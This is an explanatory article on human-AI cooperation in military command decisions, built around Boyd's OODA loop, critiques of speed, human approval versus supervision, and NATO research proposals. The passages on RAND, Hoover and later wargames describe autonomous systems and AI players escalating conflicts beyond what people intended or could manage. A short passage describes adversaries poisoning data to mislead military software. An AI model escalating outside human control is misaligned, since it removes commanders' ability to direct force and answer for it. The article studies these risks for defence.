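# Human-AI Cooperation in Military Decision-Making

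## Military decisions, the OODA loop and AI decision support

Human-AI cooperation in military decision-making is the division of command work between people and software. The software sorts incoming information, predicts what may happen next or proposes plans, and officers judge its output and give the orders. Armed forces want this help because their sensors collect more data than any staff can read and some threats leave only minutes for a response. Officers remain responsible for the consequences, so it matters how well they understand the software's output and whether they still have time to disagree with it.

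### What commanders and staffs decide

Command and control (C2) means directing military forces. It consists of understanding the situation, deciding what to do, giving orders and checking the results. The commander holds the authority to decide. The staff gathers information, works out the options and turns the decision into orders.

Military decisions differ by level of command. *Roles of AI and Simulation for Military Decision Making*, a paper by Kerbusch, Keijser and Smit for a 2018 NATO meeting, gives an example for each level. At the strategic level, the decision is whether and when to start a mission in a region. At the operational level, a joint force commander, who leads units from several services, assigns forces to an operation and specifies the effects they should achieve. NATO wrote its keystone doctrine for joint operations, *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations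 (AJP-3)*, for this level. At the tactical level, the officer in charge of air defense for a group of warships picks the frigate that will engage an incoming threat. The paper adds a technical level below that, where someone chooses the weapon and the range at which to fire it.

Orders link the levels, since an action at one level is often an instruction that starts a new round of decisions at the level below. Each level also keeps its own picture of the world, containing what matters at that level, so a radar contact that occupies a frigate captain all morning may never appear on a map at joint headquarters.

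A course of action is a candidate plan for reaching a military objective. Staffs commonly prepare more than one so that the commander can compare them and consider how the opponent would respond to each. Commanders can't test these plans in the field, because a bad one would do damage before anyone could call it off, and Kerbusch and colleagues give this as a reason to simulate them instead. They also warn that the projections from these models vary widely in precision, from an exact route to a broad indication of the opponent's likely strategy.

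Simulation of this kind is one form of decision-support system, which is software that gathers, interprets or ranks information or options for a person who makes the decision. Software that fired a missile without a person's decision would fall outside this definition. Some decision-support systems apply rules written by experts, while others use machine learning to find patterns in data. On a warship, such a system might combine radar contacts from several ships and rank them by threat.

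Demand for decision-support software has grown with multi-domain operations, in which armed forces coordinate their actions across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. A satellite crew might find a target, a cyber unit disable the radar guarding it, and an army battery fire the missile. Someone has to see quickly that three pieces of information from three organizations concern the same target. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, identifies this need for a rapid picture across domains as central to planning and to adjusting a plan once it is under way. NATO has had an Alliance Concept for Multi-Domain Operations since 2023, according to the reference list in its planning doctrine, *AJP-5*.

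### Where the OODA loop came from

Designers of these systems need a description of the decision they want to support, and they most often use the OODA loop: observe, orient, decide, act. The cognitive scientist Leslie Blaha notes in *Interactive OODA Processes for Operational Joint Human-Machine Intelligence*, another paper from the 2018 meeting, that some writers treat the loop as the accepted model of command and control.

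John Boyd (1927–1997), who invented the OODA loop, was a US Air Force fighter pilot and instructor who later worked on the design of the F-15 and F-16. He retired as a colonel in 1975 and spent the next two decades giving briefings on how people win and lose conflicts. He wrote very little prose. Air University Press published his slides and his one substantial essay as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018).

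In a note from the early 1980s, written in the margin of a critic's paper, Boyd insisted that the idea for the OODA loop came from anomalies in the flight tests of two prototype fighters, the YF-16 and YF-17. He denied the usual story that it grew out of dogfights in the Korean War. Brown and Osinga reproduce the note in *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (2025).

"Destruction and Creation" (1976) supplies the most important part of the theory, though it does not include the loop. Boyd argued that people act on mental concepts of the world and have to keep rebuilding them because the world keeps changing. They first break existing concepts into parts, which he called destructive deduction, or analysis. Then they join parts from different concepts into something new, which he called creative induction, or synthesis. In a later briefing, he illustrated this by taking skis from a ski slope, an outboard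 motor from a boat, handlebars from a bicycle and rubber treads from a toy tank, and combining them into a snowmobile.

A new concept must be internally consistent and match what people observe. Boyd warned that once a concept passes both checks, people stop looking for alternatives and start refining the one they have, while mismatches with observation accumulate. He drew support for this from Gödel's incompleteness theorems, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle and the second law of thermodynamics. Those results concern formal arithmetic, particles and closed physical systems, so they are analogies and prove nothing about a headquarters. The practical point doesn't depend on them. A staff that interprets every new report through its existing picture will learn late that the picture is wrong.

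By 1987, in a briefing called "Organic Design for Command and Control", Boyd was calling this activity orientation. He described it as the *Schwerpunkt*, or focal point, because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. He also equated the OODA loop with the command and control loop. However, the phrase "command and control" suggested a rigid, top-down approach to him, and he preferred "appreciation and leadership". In his view, leaders should give clear direction and find out what is going on without interfering.

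Boyd did not draw the OODA loop until about twenty years after he began using the term. In the 319 slides he made before the briefing that contains the drawing, "The Essence of Winning and Losing", the phrase "OODA loop" stands by itself on only five pages, none of which has a definition. Chet Richards, who turned Boyd's pencil draft into a computer graphic, recalls in *Deconstructing The Essence of Winning and Losing* (2025), on the website Slightly East of New, that the draft arrived by mail in early 1995 and that they argued for months, mostly about the arrows inside the orientation box. Boyd finished the briefing in January 1996.

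### The stages, with one aircraft

In a hypothetical case, a frigate is guarding one sector for a group of warships near a civil air route. Its radar detects an aircraft 60 kilometers away, heading for the ship at 250 meters per second and not answering the radio. The frigate's air-defense officer has four minutes to respond before the aircraft is overhead, and less if it carries missiles.

The officer starts by observing. In Boyd's diagram, observation takes in outside information (here the radar contact and the silent radio) and unfolding circumstances, such as a change in the weather or a report from another ship. It also takes in information from the rest of the loop. The corrected diagram in Air University's *Errata*, issued after a printing error cut off part of the original, has arrows labeled "feedback" and one for the unfolding interaction with the environment. What the officer has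 already decided and done changes what she looks for next. Another arrow, "implicit guidance and control", runs back from orientation to observation. If she already suspects an attack, she will watch the aircraft's height and speed, and may not think to check the airline schedule.

Orientation is the stage in which she interprets all this through experience, culture and existing beliefs. Boyd put five elements in the box, and connected each of them to every other:

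- Genetic heritage is what a person is born with, including the limits of human senses and nerves. Brown and Osinga stretch it to cover sleep, diet and mood, which is hardly heredity, though an officer at the end of a night watch would see their point.
- Cultural traditions include those of a country, a navy and a particular ship. Some crews expect a junior sailor to speak up when something looks wrong.
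- Previous experience can be her own or borrowed from others through study. Perhaps a fighter flew at the ship last week and turned away at the last moment.
- New information is whatever has just come in, such as a morning intelligence report about aircraft at a nearby base.
- Analysis and synthesis is the breaking down and rebuilding from the 1976 essay.

The 1987 list had the first three elements plus "unfolding circumstances", which Boyd later moved to observation. It treated the analyzing and combining as the process of orientation itself.

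The fifth element matters most here because it lets the officer separate fact from inference in the label "hostile fighter." She observed the aircraft's speed, heading and silence, and inferred that it was hostile. Once she realizes that an airliner whose crew had tuned to the wrong frequency would produce the same observations, she has two explanations instead of one.

The next step is decision, which Boyd also labeled "hypothesis". She chooses among explanations and responses to them, and she can also choose to go back and look again. She could ask for a friendly fighter to inspect the aircraft, or prepare to shoot. She judges that the aircraft is more likely an airliner and decides to call it on the international emergency frequency while the crew readies the ship's defenses.

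Boyd also called action a "test". The officer radios the pilot, who may or may not answer. Blaha points out that the result can affect later decisions only after the officer has observed it and combined it with everything else she knows. If the silence continues, a harmless explanation becomes less likely.

Boyd drew a second implicit-guidance arrow that runs straight from orientation to action, bypassing decision. It represents what practiced people do without choosing to. The frigate's crew, having drilled for this many times, may be at their stations before the officer finishes her sentence. In *Boyd's OODA Loop*, Richards (2020) argues that most actions in a conflict should happen this way, without written or detailed spoken orders. To achieve this, Boyd recommended putting people with different skills through the same varied situations together until they formed similar pictures of events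 and needed few words.

Following the arrow is dangerous if the shared picture is wrong, because everybody acts on it at once without stopping to question it. That risk may be tolerable for closing hatches or turning the ship. Before firing on an aircraft that could be full of passengers, an explicit decision is worth the seconds it takes.

### Why the four-box circle is wrong

Most published versions of the OODA loop show four boxes in a ring, with the lesson that whoever goes round faster wins. Richards insists that Boyd never drew it that way, but Boyd contributed to the misreading by how he talked about the loop. As late as 1989, he was still describing it as a plain sequence of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, according to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*.

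Jim Storr, a British officer whom Richards quotes, rejected the circular model and concluded that there is no OODA loop. An army division apparently needs 24 hours to carry out an operation and at least 12 to plan one, so a full circuit should take 36 hours or more. Yet divisions in the 1991 Gulf War reacted far faster. Storr argued that military forces observe, orient and act all the time and make decisions now and then, rather than waiting until they have acted to observe again.

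Brown and Osinga reply that Boyd never supposed there was only one loop. Every unit has its own, and cycles are longer at higher headquarters because they handle more events. The faster cycles of lower units should fit inside the slower ones above them. This answers the arithmetic objection reasonably well, since a battalion can respond within the hour while the division's plan follows a slower cycle. Boyd's 1996 sketch already allows for continuous observing and acting, so Storr's objection does little harm to it, though it does refute the ring diagram.

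Because nearly everything in the sketch feeds into everything else, the sketch is vague, and it is hard to imagine an event that would prove it wrong. Blaha treats it as a conceptual description that doesn't specify how any stage works, and researchers have proposed several revised loops to fill in the detail. For someone designing decision support, it works more like a checklist. A designer working from the ring might build a tool that delivers an answer to the "decide" box, whereas one working from the sketch would also consider the officer's orientation, which will determine whether she notices the answer and how she interprets it.

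### Situation awareness

Psychologists and engineers who study operators of complex equipment use the term "situation awareness" for much of what the OODA loop describes. Situation awareness has three levels, each building on the one before: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next.

Kerbusch and colleagues map the three levels of situation awareness onto Boyd's stages. Level 1, perception, is part of observing: the frigate's officer knows there is an aircraft, where it is and how fast it is moving. The other two levels are part of orienting. At level 2, comprehension, she understands that a silent aircraft on this heading could be an attacker or a lost airliner. At level 3, projection, she works out that an attacker would reach firing range in perhaps two minutes, and that an airliner on its usual route should turn north before then, so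 she knows to watch for that turn. She will use projection again at the decision stage, when she imagines what each response would lead to.

In this account, people build a model of the world as they observe and orient. The model may exist only in an officer's head, or it may be the shared display that military staffs call the common operational picture. In either case, its structure may turn out to be inadequate because it leaves out something important. A display without civil flight schedules has this defect, which more accurate radar wouldn't fix.

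Situation awareness and orientation don't match exactly. Situation awareness describes what a person knows at a given moment, while orientation also includes the habits and beliefs that led her to see it that way. Two officers can perceive the same contacts on the same screen and disagree about what they mean. Software designers can greatly improve perception (level 1 of situation awareness) by improving the screen, but differences in comprehension (level 2) often come from training and experience, which the screen can't supply.

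### Approving and supervising

Suppose the frigate has software that assesses the aircraft, classifies it as hostile and selects a missile. The navy could connect the officer to this software in two ways.

In one arrangement, often called "human in the loop", an officer must approve each action the ship's software recommends, such as firing a missile at an aircraft. In the other, often called "human on the loop", the software acts by itself while the officer watches and can intervene to stop it. The two are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the officer does nothing, because the ship then holds its fire in the first arrangement and shoots at the aircraft in the second.

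Requiring an officer to approve the system's recommendation takes time, and a sea-skimming missile may leave none. Approval can also become a formality if the officer has no way to check the recommendation. Having a person supervise the system is fast, but it relies on them noticing mistakes in work they aren't doing themselves. The National Academies committee cites decades of research in which people overseeing automation were slower to notice and understand problems, known as the out-of-the-loop problem.

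In Boyd's terms, a person still makes an explicit decision when the officer must approve each engagement. If she only supervises the software, she no longer decides on each engagement, and she must observe and orient to the software as well as the aircraft. She has the same four minutes to follow the aircraft and judge whether the software has assessed it correctly.

A ship's captain can use different arrangements for different targets. The captain might let the defenses fire under human supervision at incoming missiles, because they carry no crew and leave no time to confer, but require human approval before firing at anything that could have people aboard. Neither arrangement guarantees meaningful human control, which requires that people understand a system well enough, and in time, to direct it and answer for its effects. An officer who has the authority to approve a recommendation but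 can't assess it lacks that control.

### From Boyd to generative AI

Boyd's writing on the subject, from the 1976 essay to the finished sketch of 1996, is about people. He was suspicious of technical fixes. In one of his command and control slides, which Brown and Osinga reprint, he complains that the armed forces responded to a series of command fiascos with plans for better sensors, computers and satellites, all tied into one giant system. He wanted them to build on people's ability to work together without spelling everything out.

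Researchers at a 2018 NATO meeting on big data and AI applied Boyd's OODA loop to AI, which he had not done himself. Kerbusch and his colleagues looked for places in the loop where AI could help, and Blaha proposed that machines have their own OODA loop, which designers should connect to the human one. A 2022 National Academies report, requested by the US Air Force's research laboratory, focused instead on what people and AI systems need from each other to work as a team. The report treated AI as a highly capable form of automation and relied heavily on some forty years of research into how people cope with automated equipment.

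They had started work in May 2021, before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made generative AI widely familiar. Staff work consists largely of text. Officers condense reports, write assessments, set out courses of action and draft orders, and a language model can now attempt all of these tasks. Earlier decision-support systems mostly gave the commander recognizable computer output, such as a ranked list or a colored map. A generated course of action can look exactly like one written by a staff officer, and the commander may be unable to tell how much of it anyone has checked.

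## Whether a faster decision cycle gives an advantage

Armed forces widely expect AI to help them by speeding up decisions. The US military is working toward Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), a plan to connect every service's sensors in one network. McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues (2023) explain in *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* that one of its goals is to cut the time needed for combat decisions from days to hours. Johnson (2022) writes in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* that Chinese researchers writing in *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the People's Liberation Army, expect AI to automate the OODA loop for the command of autonomous weapons.

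### The case for speed

The side that completes its decision cycle first changes the situation by acting, so the slower side's decision responds to a situation that no longer exists. The slower side then has to start observing again. If this keeps happening, it falls further behind each time.

Bryant (2003), in *Critique, Explore, Compare, and Adapt (CECA)*, a report for Canada's defense research agency, illustrates the idea with the usual story of air combat over Korea, though Boyd denied that the loop originated there. American F-86 pilots generally beat the technically superior MiG-15. In this account, they could see more from the cockpit and had hydraulic controls, so they reacted sooner, and after several turns they were in position to fire. Bryant adds that the advantage should also spread upward through an army, because a platoon that works out its situation quickly can report sooner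 to its company, which can then decide sooner. He also notes that NATO militaries adopted the loop as doctrine without examining it very critically.

In some cases, a faster decision cycle clearly gives an advantage. Suppose a truck that launches rockets drives away 10 minutes after a drone first reports it. An artillery headquarters that needs 12 minutes to order a strike will be too late, however good its judgment.

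### How much time AI can save

How much software can speed up this headquarters depends on how much of the 12-minute cycle it can shorten. Suppose processing the drone's data takes six minutes, and officers spend the other six discussing the target and approving the strike. Software that makes the processing ten times faster cuts it to 0.6 minutes and the whole cycle to 6.6, making the headquarters about 1.8 times as fast as before.

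Computer engineers know the general rule as Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of the cycle becomes s times faster, the whole cycle speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The term 1 − p is the share of the original time that stays the same, and p/s is what remains of the share that the software speeds up. Here p is 0.5 and s is 10, so the gain is 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. However fast the software becomes, the gain can't exceed 1/(1 − p), which is 2 in this example.

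| Change to the 12-minute cycle | Processing (minutes) | Officers' work (minutes) | Total (minutes) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 12 | 1.0 |
| Processing 10 times faster | 0.6 | 6 | 6.6 | 1.8 |
| Processing 100 times faster | 0.06 | 6 | 6.06 | 2.0 |
| Processing 10 times faster, plus 2 minutes to check the output | 0.6 | 8 | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| Processing 10 times faster, discussion cut by half | 0.6 | 3 | 3.6 | 3.3 |

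Replacing software that does the task ten times as fast with software that does it a hundred times as fast saves another 32 seconds. Spending two minutes checking the output uses up more than a third of the time the software saved. Trials of AI planning tools have recorded savings in staff time, but a saving on one task shortens the whole cycle only in proportion to that task's share of it.

After the tenfold improvement, the officers' six-minute discussion makes up 91 percent of the cycle. Anyone who wants more speed will therefore try to shorten the discussion or let the software act without one. A headquarters can reduce human control this way without having decided to, by trying to cut the largest remaining delay.

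### Three revised loops

The formula treats the cycle as a fixed amount of work that the headquarters does once, in order. In practice, a headquarters repeats steps, waits for results and sometimes pursues the wrong goal quickly. Psychologists and defense researchers have revised the OODA loop to include these behaviors, and each revision changes how much a faster cycle helps.

Robert Rousseau and Richard Breton published the modular OODA loop, or M-OODA, in 2004. The ring diagram of the OODA loop doesn't show when a stage is finished. M-OODA replaces the stages with four modules for gathering data, understanding the situation, selecting an action and carrying it out. Each module contains a process, its result, and a control function that checks whether the result is good enough to pass on. If it isn't, the module can repeat its work or request more from an earlier module.

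In the artillery headquarters, the control function might be a rule that nobody proposes a strike until two sensors agree that the vehicle is a launcher. Even if software identifies the vehicle in seconds from one image, the headquarters will still wait for a second drone to confirm it. A commander could relax the rule when time is short. M-OODA is useful because it makes the rule visible, so that someone has to choose it.

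In 2005, the Swedish psychologist Bo Brehmer added delays to Boyd's OODA loop. His dynamic OODA loop combines Boyd's stages with a model from control engineering, in which a decision-maker steers something that responds late. An order takes time to produce action, the action takes time to have an effect, and news of the effect takes time to come back. The ring diagram omits these delays, which encourages people to believe that only the time spent deciding matters.

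Suppose the guns need four minutes from the order until their shells land. The headquarters that has cut its cycle to 6.6 minutes will hit the spot 10.6 minutes after the first sighting, about half a minute after the truck has gone. If a drone then needs five minutes to report the result, the staff will learn of it at 15.6 minutes. If they started a new cycle right after the first order, they will have ordered a second strike at 13.2 minutes, without knowing what the first one did. Faster guns or a drone kept overhead might help this headquarters more than better software.

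Bryant argued that the OODA loop starts when something happens and leaves out the commander's goals, so it offers no guidance on what information to look for. He also thought it assumed that facts present themselves to an unbiased observer, whereas people need prior beliefs to make sense of what they see. He mocked this assumption with a story about four philosophers who see a white sheep from a train. Each draws a more cautious conclusion than the last, until the fourth will admit only to having had a perception.

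His alternative, the CECA loop, begins with two mental models. The conceptual model represents how the operation should go according to the plan, and the situation model represents how things stand now. The commander works through four phases:

- Critique: ask which of the plan's assumptions would ruin it if they were false, and work out what information would test them.
- Explore: collect that information, while also watching for anything important that nobody thought to ask about.
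- Compare: look for places where the situation no longer matches the plan.
- Adapt: ignore the mismatch if it is trivial, change the means of reaching the goal, or change the goal.

Suppose the headquarters plans to ambush rocket trucks on the road to a depot where it believes they reload. During the critique phase, an officer points out that the plan fails if the trucks reload somewhere else. She sends a drone, which finds the depot empty. The staff can now watch other roads, or give up the ambush and move air defenses to the town the rockets have been hitting. A staff using a faster version of the old cycle might have processed every image of the depot road in seconds and kept waiting there for the trucks.

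Part of this criticism does not apply to Boyd's finished sketch, which has an arrow showing that orientation guides observation. But the sketch has no box for a plan or a goal. CECA adds these, so a designer of decision support can use it to build software that tests a plan's assumptions instead of reporting everything its sensors detect.

### Quality, timing and scale

In *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* (2021), Owen Daniels, then at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organization, applies these doubts about the loop to AI. Daniels argues that armed forces that think of AI mainly as a way to act faster will neglect its other uses and its risks.

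A quicker decision may be a worse one. If the artillery headquarters correctly identifies nine vehicles in ten when it takes 12 minutes but only seven in ten when it takes 6.6, it will still destroy more launchers with the faster cycle, because it never catches any with the slower one. It will also fire on three wrong vehicles in every ten. Whether the faster cycle is an improvement depends on who is in those vehicles, which a measure of speed does not capture.

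Timing matters separately from speed. Daniels drew here on *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat* (Luft, 2023), an essay by the Canadian officer Alastair Luft, who observes that many battles would have ended differently if the fastest side always won. Luft opens with the Japanese swordsman Miyamoto Musashi's advice to learn an opponent's rhythm and then use one he doesn't expect. Soldiers in an ambush who fire as soon as they see the first truck will stop only that truck, but if they wait a minute they may stop the column. Good software could help them choose when to fire, but its value would then come from prediction rather than a shorter decision cycle.

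Daniels also objects that phrases like "outpacing the adversary's OODA loop" imply that opponents decide as we do. Opponents may have different information and understand the situation differently. An insurgent group that intends to outlast a foreign army over ten years isn't trying to respond to each of the army's moves, so the army gains little by making them faster.

His last conceptual objection is that a campaign differs in scale from a duel between two pilots, who each have few inputs and one opponent. A campaign involves many people who work through cycles of different lengths and depend on each other's output, so a mistake in one intelligence report can affect decisions far from where it began. Staffs that act quickly on the report have less chance to catch the mistake. Boyd's defenders nest the loops, which partly describes such an organization but doesn't show that making all of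 the loops faster would improve it.

Thomas Greenwood and Frank Hoffman accept that Boyd's loop needs to be adapted for strategy. Their *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy* (Marine Corps Association, 2025) proposes a "4 D" model whose stages are discovery, design, decide, and disseminate or monitor. Discovery includes trying to understand the opponent and one's own side, and design means framing the problem and developing options continuously. Unlike a fighter pilot, a general staff has time for this work.

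Some of Daniels's technical worries are out of date. He wrote that AI could recognize images only under limited conditions, and image recognition has since improved a great deal. His conceptual objections would hold even for software that never made an error. It still seems sensible to start, as he recommended, with logistics, maintenance and personnel, where armed forces have plenty of representative data and no enemy is trying to corrupt it.

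### What happens to orientation

Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, goes further than Daniels. He argues that AI cannot replace a commander's judgment or even reliably complement it in strategic decisions, and that spreading AI through the armed forces makes human judgment more important. His argument depends on separating prediction from judgment. Software predicts when it fills in missing information, such as where a truck will go next. Judgment means deciding what is worth doing with that information, including when to stop fighting and which interests justify soldiers' deaths.

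Johnson doubts that militaries can keep software to prediction and leave judgment to people. Software that selects what a commander sees already influences her judgment. Restricting AI to low-level decisions won't contain its effects either, because a sergeant's mistake in a tense border area can become a problem for two governments.

Johnson also uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on accidents. Perrow called a system tightly coupled when one event follows another so quickly that people have little time to intervene. Accidents are hard to prevent in such a system if it is also complex, meaning that nobody can foresee how failures will combine. When software shortens the decision cycle, it couples a military organization more tightly, because people have less time to notice errors. Johnson gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 used the time he had to judge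 that a computer warning of an incoming missile was false. The system had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as a launch.

Johnson expects problems at both the bottom and the top of the chain of command. Junior leaders will have to assess the software's predictions and their ethical implications in the middle of a fight. Generals with a live picture of that fight will be tempted to run it themselves, and the officers below them will get less practice at making decisions. Both problems would weaken mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and let them work out how. Mission command itself makes a force faster, because a unit that knows its commander's purpose needn't wait for permission.

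Johnson's argument rests on theory and historical cases, and part of it is out of date. He was writing about systems trained for one narrow task, and he held that people, unlike machines, can reason from unfamiliar evidence to the best explanation. General-purpose language models now do this routinely. His point about judgment is less dated. An AI model could give a government good advice on when to seek peace, but the government would still have to decide whether to take it and answer for the result.

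*Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (Raska, 2025), a policy note for an international commission on military AI, describes where the pursuit of speed could lead. In Raska's "AI-driven loop", software observes and orients by combining data from many sources, and automated systems increasingly decide and act as well, within mission limits that people set beforehand. Raska says this remains largely theoretical, though he sees early versions in some surveillance networks and decision-support systems. Singapore's armed forces, for instance, have been testing software that matches weapons to targets and proposes strike options.

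Raska warns of a "digital fog of war", in which several AI systems of varying reliability interpret each event faster than an officer can check where their conclusions came from. An unnamed specialist in military AI told him that armed forces aim their sensors based on what they have already analyzed, and analyze what they already believe they need to know. Speeding up this cycle returns the staff to its own assumptions sooner. An opponent who understands those assumptions can feed the system false data that fits them. Raska therefore wants commanders to be able to question and override the software, and wants developers to test it against deliberate deception.

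Boyd's defenders reply that he would have agreed with most of this, since he too put orientation first. Raska notes that Boyd saw the real advantage in disrupting the opponent's orientation, and speed as only one way to do it. Johnson, who is sympathetic to this reading, adds that Boyd's loop is an analogy for how commanders cope with change and was never meant as a tested model of war. Their reply refutes the criticism that Boyd cared only about tempo. But if they are right, his work doesn't support the argument that AI will win by shortening the cycle, because software can make a headquarters as fast as a practiced crew without giving it the crew's shared understanding.

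### Staying in step with events

*Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026), a proposal from the US National Defense University, concludes that commanders need synchronization as well as tempo, meaning that their understanding has to stay aligned with events throughout the decision cycle. The paper covers efforts to influence what people believe and how they behave. Public opinion during a crisis keeps shifting while a headquarters decides how to respond. A staff that surveys the situation only once, at the start, may carry out a well-reasoned decision about conditions that have already changed. If it slows down to follow the changes, it may miss the chance to act.

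If the artillery headquarters has only a single drone image from the start of a 12-minute cycle, the officer who gives the order at the end is relying on 12-minute-old information. If software updates the picture every minute, her information is at most a minute old, even though the cycle is no shorter. She still can't hit a truck that leaves after ten minutes, but she can see that it has gone and avoid shelling an empty field.

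In *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2* (2026), Murray and colleagues propose that machines observe, orient and act continuously within limits set by a person, who supervises the cycle and takes direct control at the point of decision. They reject letting a machine make that decision, because nobody would then be accountable for the use of force.

Their articles are conceptual and do not test the arrangement. The arrangement also leaves Johnson's difficulty unresolved. A commander who steps in at the moment of decision has to rely on the machine's orientation, and if she takes the time to form her own, that time again makes up most of the cycle. Frequent updates keep a staff's information current, but each update can still contain a wrong interpretation.

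### What a small group of experts thought

There is a little evidence on whether people with command experience find the loop useful for joint operations. McCarthy and colleagues work for Sonalysts, a US company that was designing a simulated task for research on human-AI teams. They invited 13 of the company's employees, all with military backgrounds and experience of command and control, to complete a survey, and 12 did. When asked whether the OODA loop was a good metaphor for how JADC2 operations are conducted, seven said yes, two said possibly, two said no, and one didn't know.

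One of the two respondents who rejected the loop thought it might suit tactical fighting but not the higher levels of command, where JADC2 should be most valuable. This respondent preferred to picture a network in which information flows between people, machines and organizations. The other suggested the six-phase process that joint staffs use for targeting. Of the respondents who were more favorable, one thought the loop applied to active operations but not to the earlier period of deterrence, when there is less urgency. Another called it "almost inescapable" and described the present task as compressing its first three stages.

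Twelve coworkers at one company can't represent the armed forces. McCarthy and colleagues found that many of the twelve didn't know the joint concept well, and five couldn't say how a JADC2 team is organized. At most, the answers show that experienced people disagree about the loop mostly over scale, as Daniels did.

### When both sides are fast

People who argue for speed usually imagine one fast side and one slow one. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Wong and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, examined what might happen if every side had fast machines. They ran a wargame set in a future where China is the dominant power in its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance against it. All four countries had AI and autonomous systems. In *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), a RAND interview, Wong said the question behind the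 game was whether escalation can happen at machine speed if decisions do.

In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that nobody intended. Wong recalled that the machines escalated in ways the human side did not expect and could not manage. The fighting grew until people died, and after the first deaths the players treated it as a different game. Her team had wondered beforehand whether robots might destroy each other without anyone much caring. To signal resolve, players also changed how much autonomy their systems had, but the same change reduces a player's ability to back down.

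Wong and colleagues concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals between opponents, especially signals that one side wants to de-escalate. Daniels reports this as an event in the game, whereas RAND's summary lists it among the implications. The difference matters because a single exploratory game can show how escalation might happen, but not how likely it is. The game also predates the language models that armed forces are now considering for staff work.

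Later work has widened the concern. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington research center CSIS, describes a literature on "flash wars", in which fast autonomous weapons start a conflict that nobody chose, and on planners in headquarters who rely on opaque AI recommendations. The news site Breaking Defense describes a Hoover Institution tabletop game about a crisis in the South China Sea, in which both superpowers deploy large numbers of uncrewed boats, submarines and aircraft. Some run on AI. Others are controlled remotely, which limits what their operators can perceive even when the link works. A slower, human-controlled system can therefore also leave an officer with a poor understanding of a crisis.

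*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, September 2026) describes a wargame in which AI players ran two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. League and Dawson say that nobody yet knows why such players escalate. Commanders can build pauses into the decision cycle if the cause is the pace of events. If the tendency comes from how developers trained the models, a pause will help only if the people using it are prepared to reject the model's recommendations.

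## Where data and AI enter the decision cycle: proposals at NATO's 2018 meeting

About 300 researchers and military specialists from some 20 NATO countries met in Bordeaux from May 30 to June 1, 2018, and discussed which parts of a decision to assign to software. NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO), through which member countries do defense research together, held the meeting to help them decide which technology to buy, which research to fund and how to run operations.

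In *NATO focuses on big data and artificial intelligence*, Corrie Poland reported for the US Air Force that participants asked how data could help predict an attack and how commanders could make informed decisions quickly. Much of the discussion was about how to get usable data. Roberto Guerrero, who oversaw operational energy for the US Air Force, said his office had trouble getting enough accurate data on the fuel used by the Air Force's own aircraft. Data about an opponent are harder to get because the opponent has reasons to hide them.

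Participants also worried about "poisoned" data, which has been deliberately corrupted to make software give wrong results. An opponent might, for example, fly the same harmless route every week until the software treats it as normal, and then attack along it. Another problem was how to integrate human and autonomous decision support. If a program rates a ship as a threat but an intelligence officer rates it as harmless, the commander needs a way to weigh the two assessments.

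Thomas Killion, NATO's chief scientist at the time, said in an interview for Defence IQ's *Transforming ISR capabilities through AI, Machine Learning and Big Data* that in many cases AI's real effect on military decisions lay in the future. Most of the speakers' proposals were untested. Blaha's paper and one by Karel van den Bosch and Adelbert Bronkhorst focused on the partnership between a person and a machine, while Kerbusch and colleagues covered the whole decision process.

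### A world model for playing out options

Kerbusch, Keijser and Smit, of the Dutch research organization TNO, analyzed several military procedures, including targeting, operations planning and air defense at sea, and combined them with the OODA loop. Their scheme centers on the world model that people build as they observe and orient, including their uncertainties and assumptions. At the decide stage, the staff uses this model to project where each option might lead.

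Kerbusch and colleagues use the example of a force that wants to cut an opponent's income by disrupting its oil production. The world model would contain wells, pipelines, refineries and roads, and perhaps the people who run them. Staff considering an attack on a pipeline junction can use the model to estimate how long the opponent's stored oil would last and whether trucks could replace the pipeline. The simulation may also show which places or moments deserve attention, such as the day the storage tanks would be empty.

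This is simple in principle, but Kerbusch and colleagues acknowledged that building the model takes enormous effort. They thought armed forces should use AI only where it improves decisions or makes the process easier, and they warned against building systems just because it is possible. They did not say how to measure the improvement.

Their scheme gives AI four roles in the decision process, which the oil example can illustrate:

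- Sensing means recognizing patterns in large amounts of data, such as finding tanker trucks in thousands of satellite images.
- Situation understanding means working out how things are related and what nobody can observe directly, such as where the opponent intends to sell the oil.
- Plan generation means searching for courses of action that reach a goal, while allowing for uncertainty about the situation.
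- Learning means updating what the staff knows when an assumption fails. If the opponent starts moving oil by truck at night, every other step has to take account of it.

These roles depend on each other. A program that generates plans can predict their results only as well as the staff understands the present situation, so better planning software won't compensate for a poor model of the oil network.

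### Working beside an analyst

AI can support the person responsible for any step of the decision cycle in different ways. As an expert system, it supplies knowledge or the result of a calculation, which the person accepts or rejects. As a virtual team member, it works with the person on a more equal footing toward a common goal, for example by asking questions. It can also replace the person and make that step's decisions autonomously. People elsewhere in the process still have to work with those decisions, so they need reasons to trust them.

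Kerbusch and colleagues' most interesting suggestion is a "virtual analyst", a team member that keeps challenging a human analyst's assumptions, hypotheses and biases. If the human analyst had marked one refinery as the opponent's main source of income, the virtual analyst could ask when she last checked that and point to recent images of trucks taking crude oil towards the border. Bryant wanted staffs to criticize their own plans in a similar way, but he relied on fellow officers to raise the objections.

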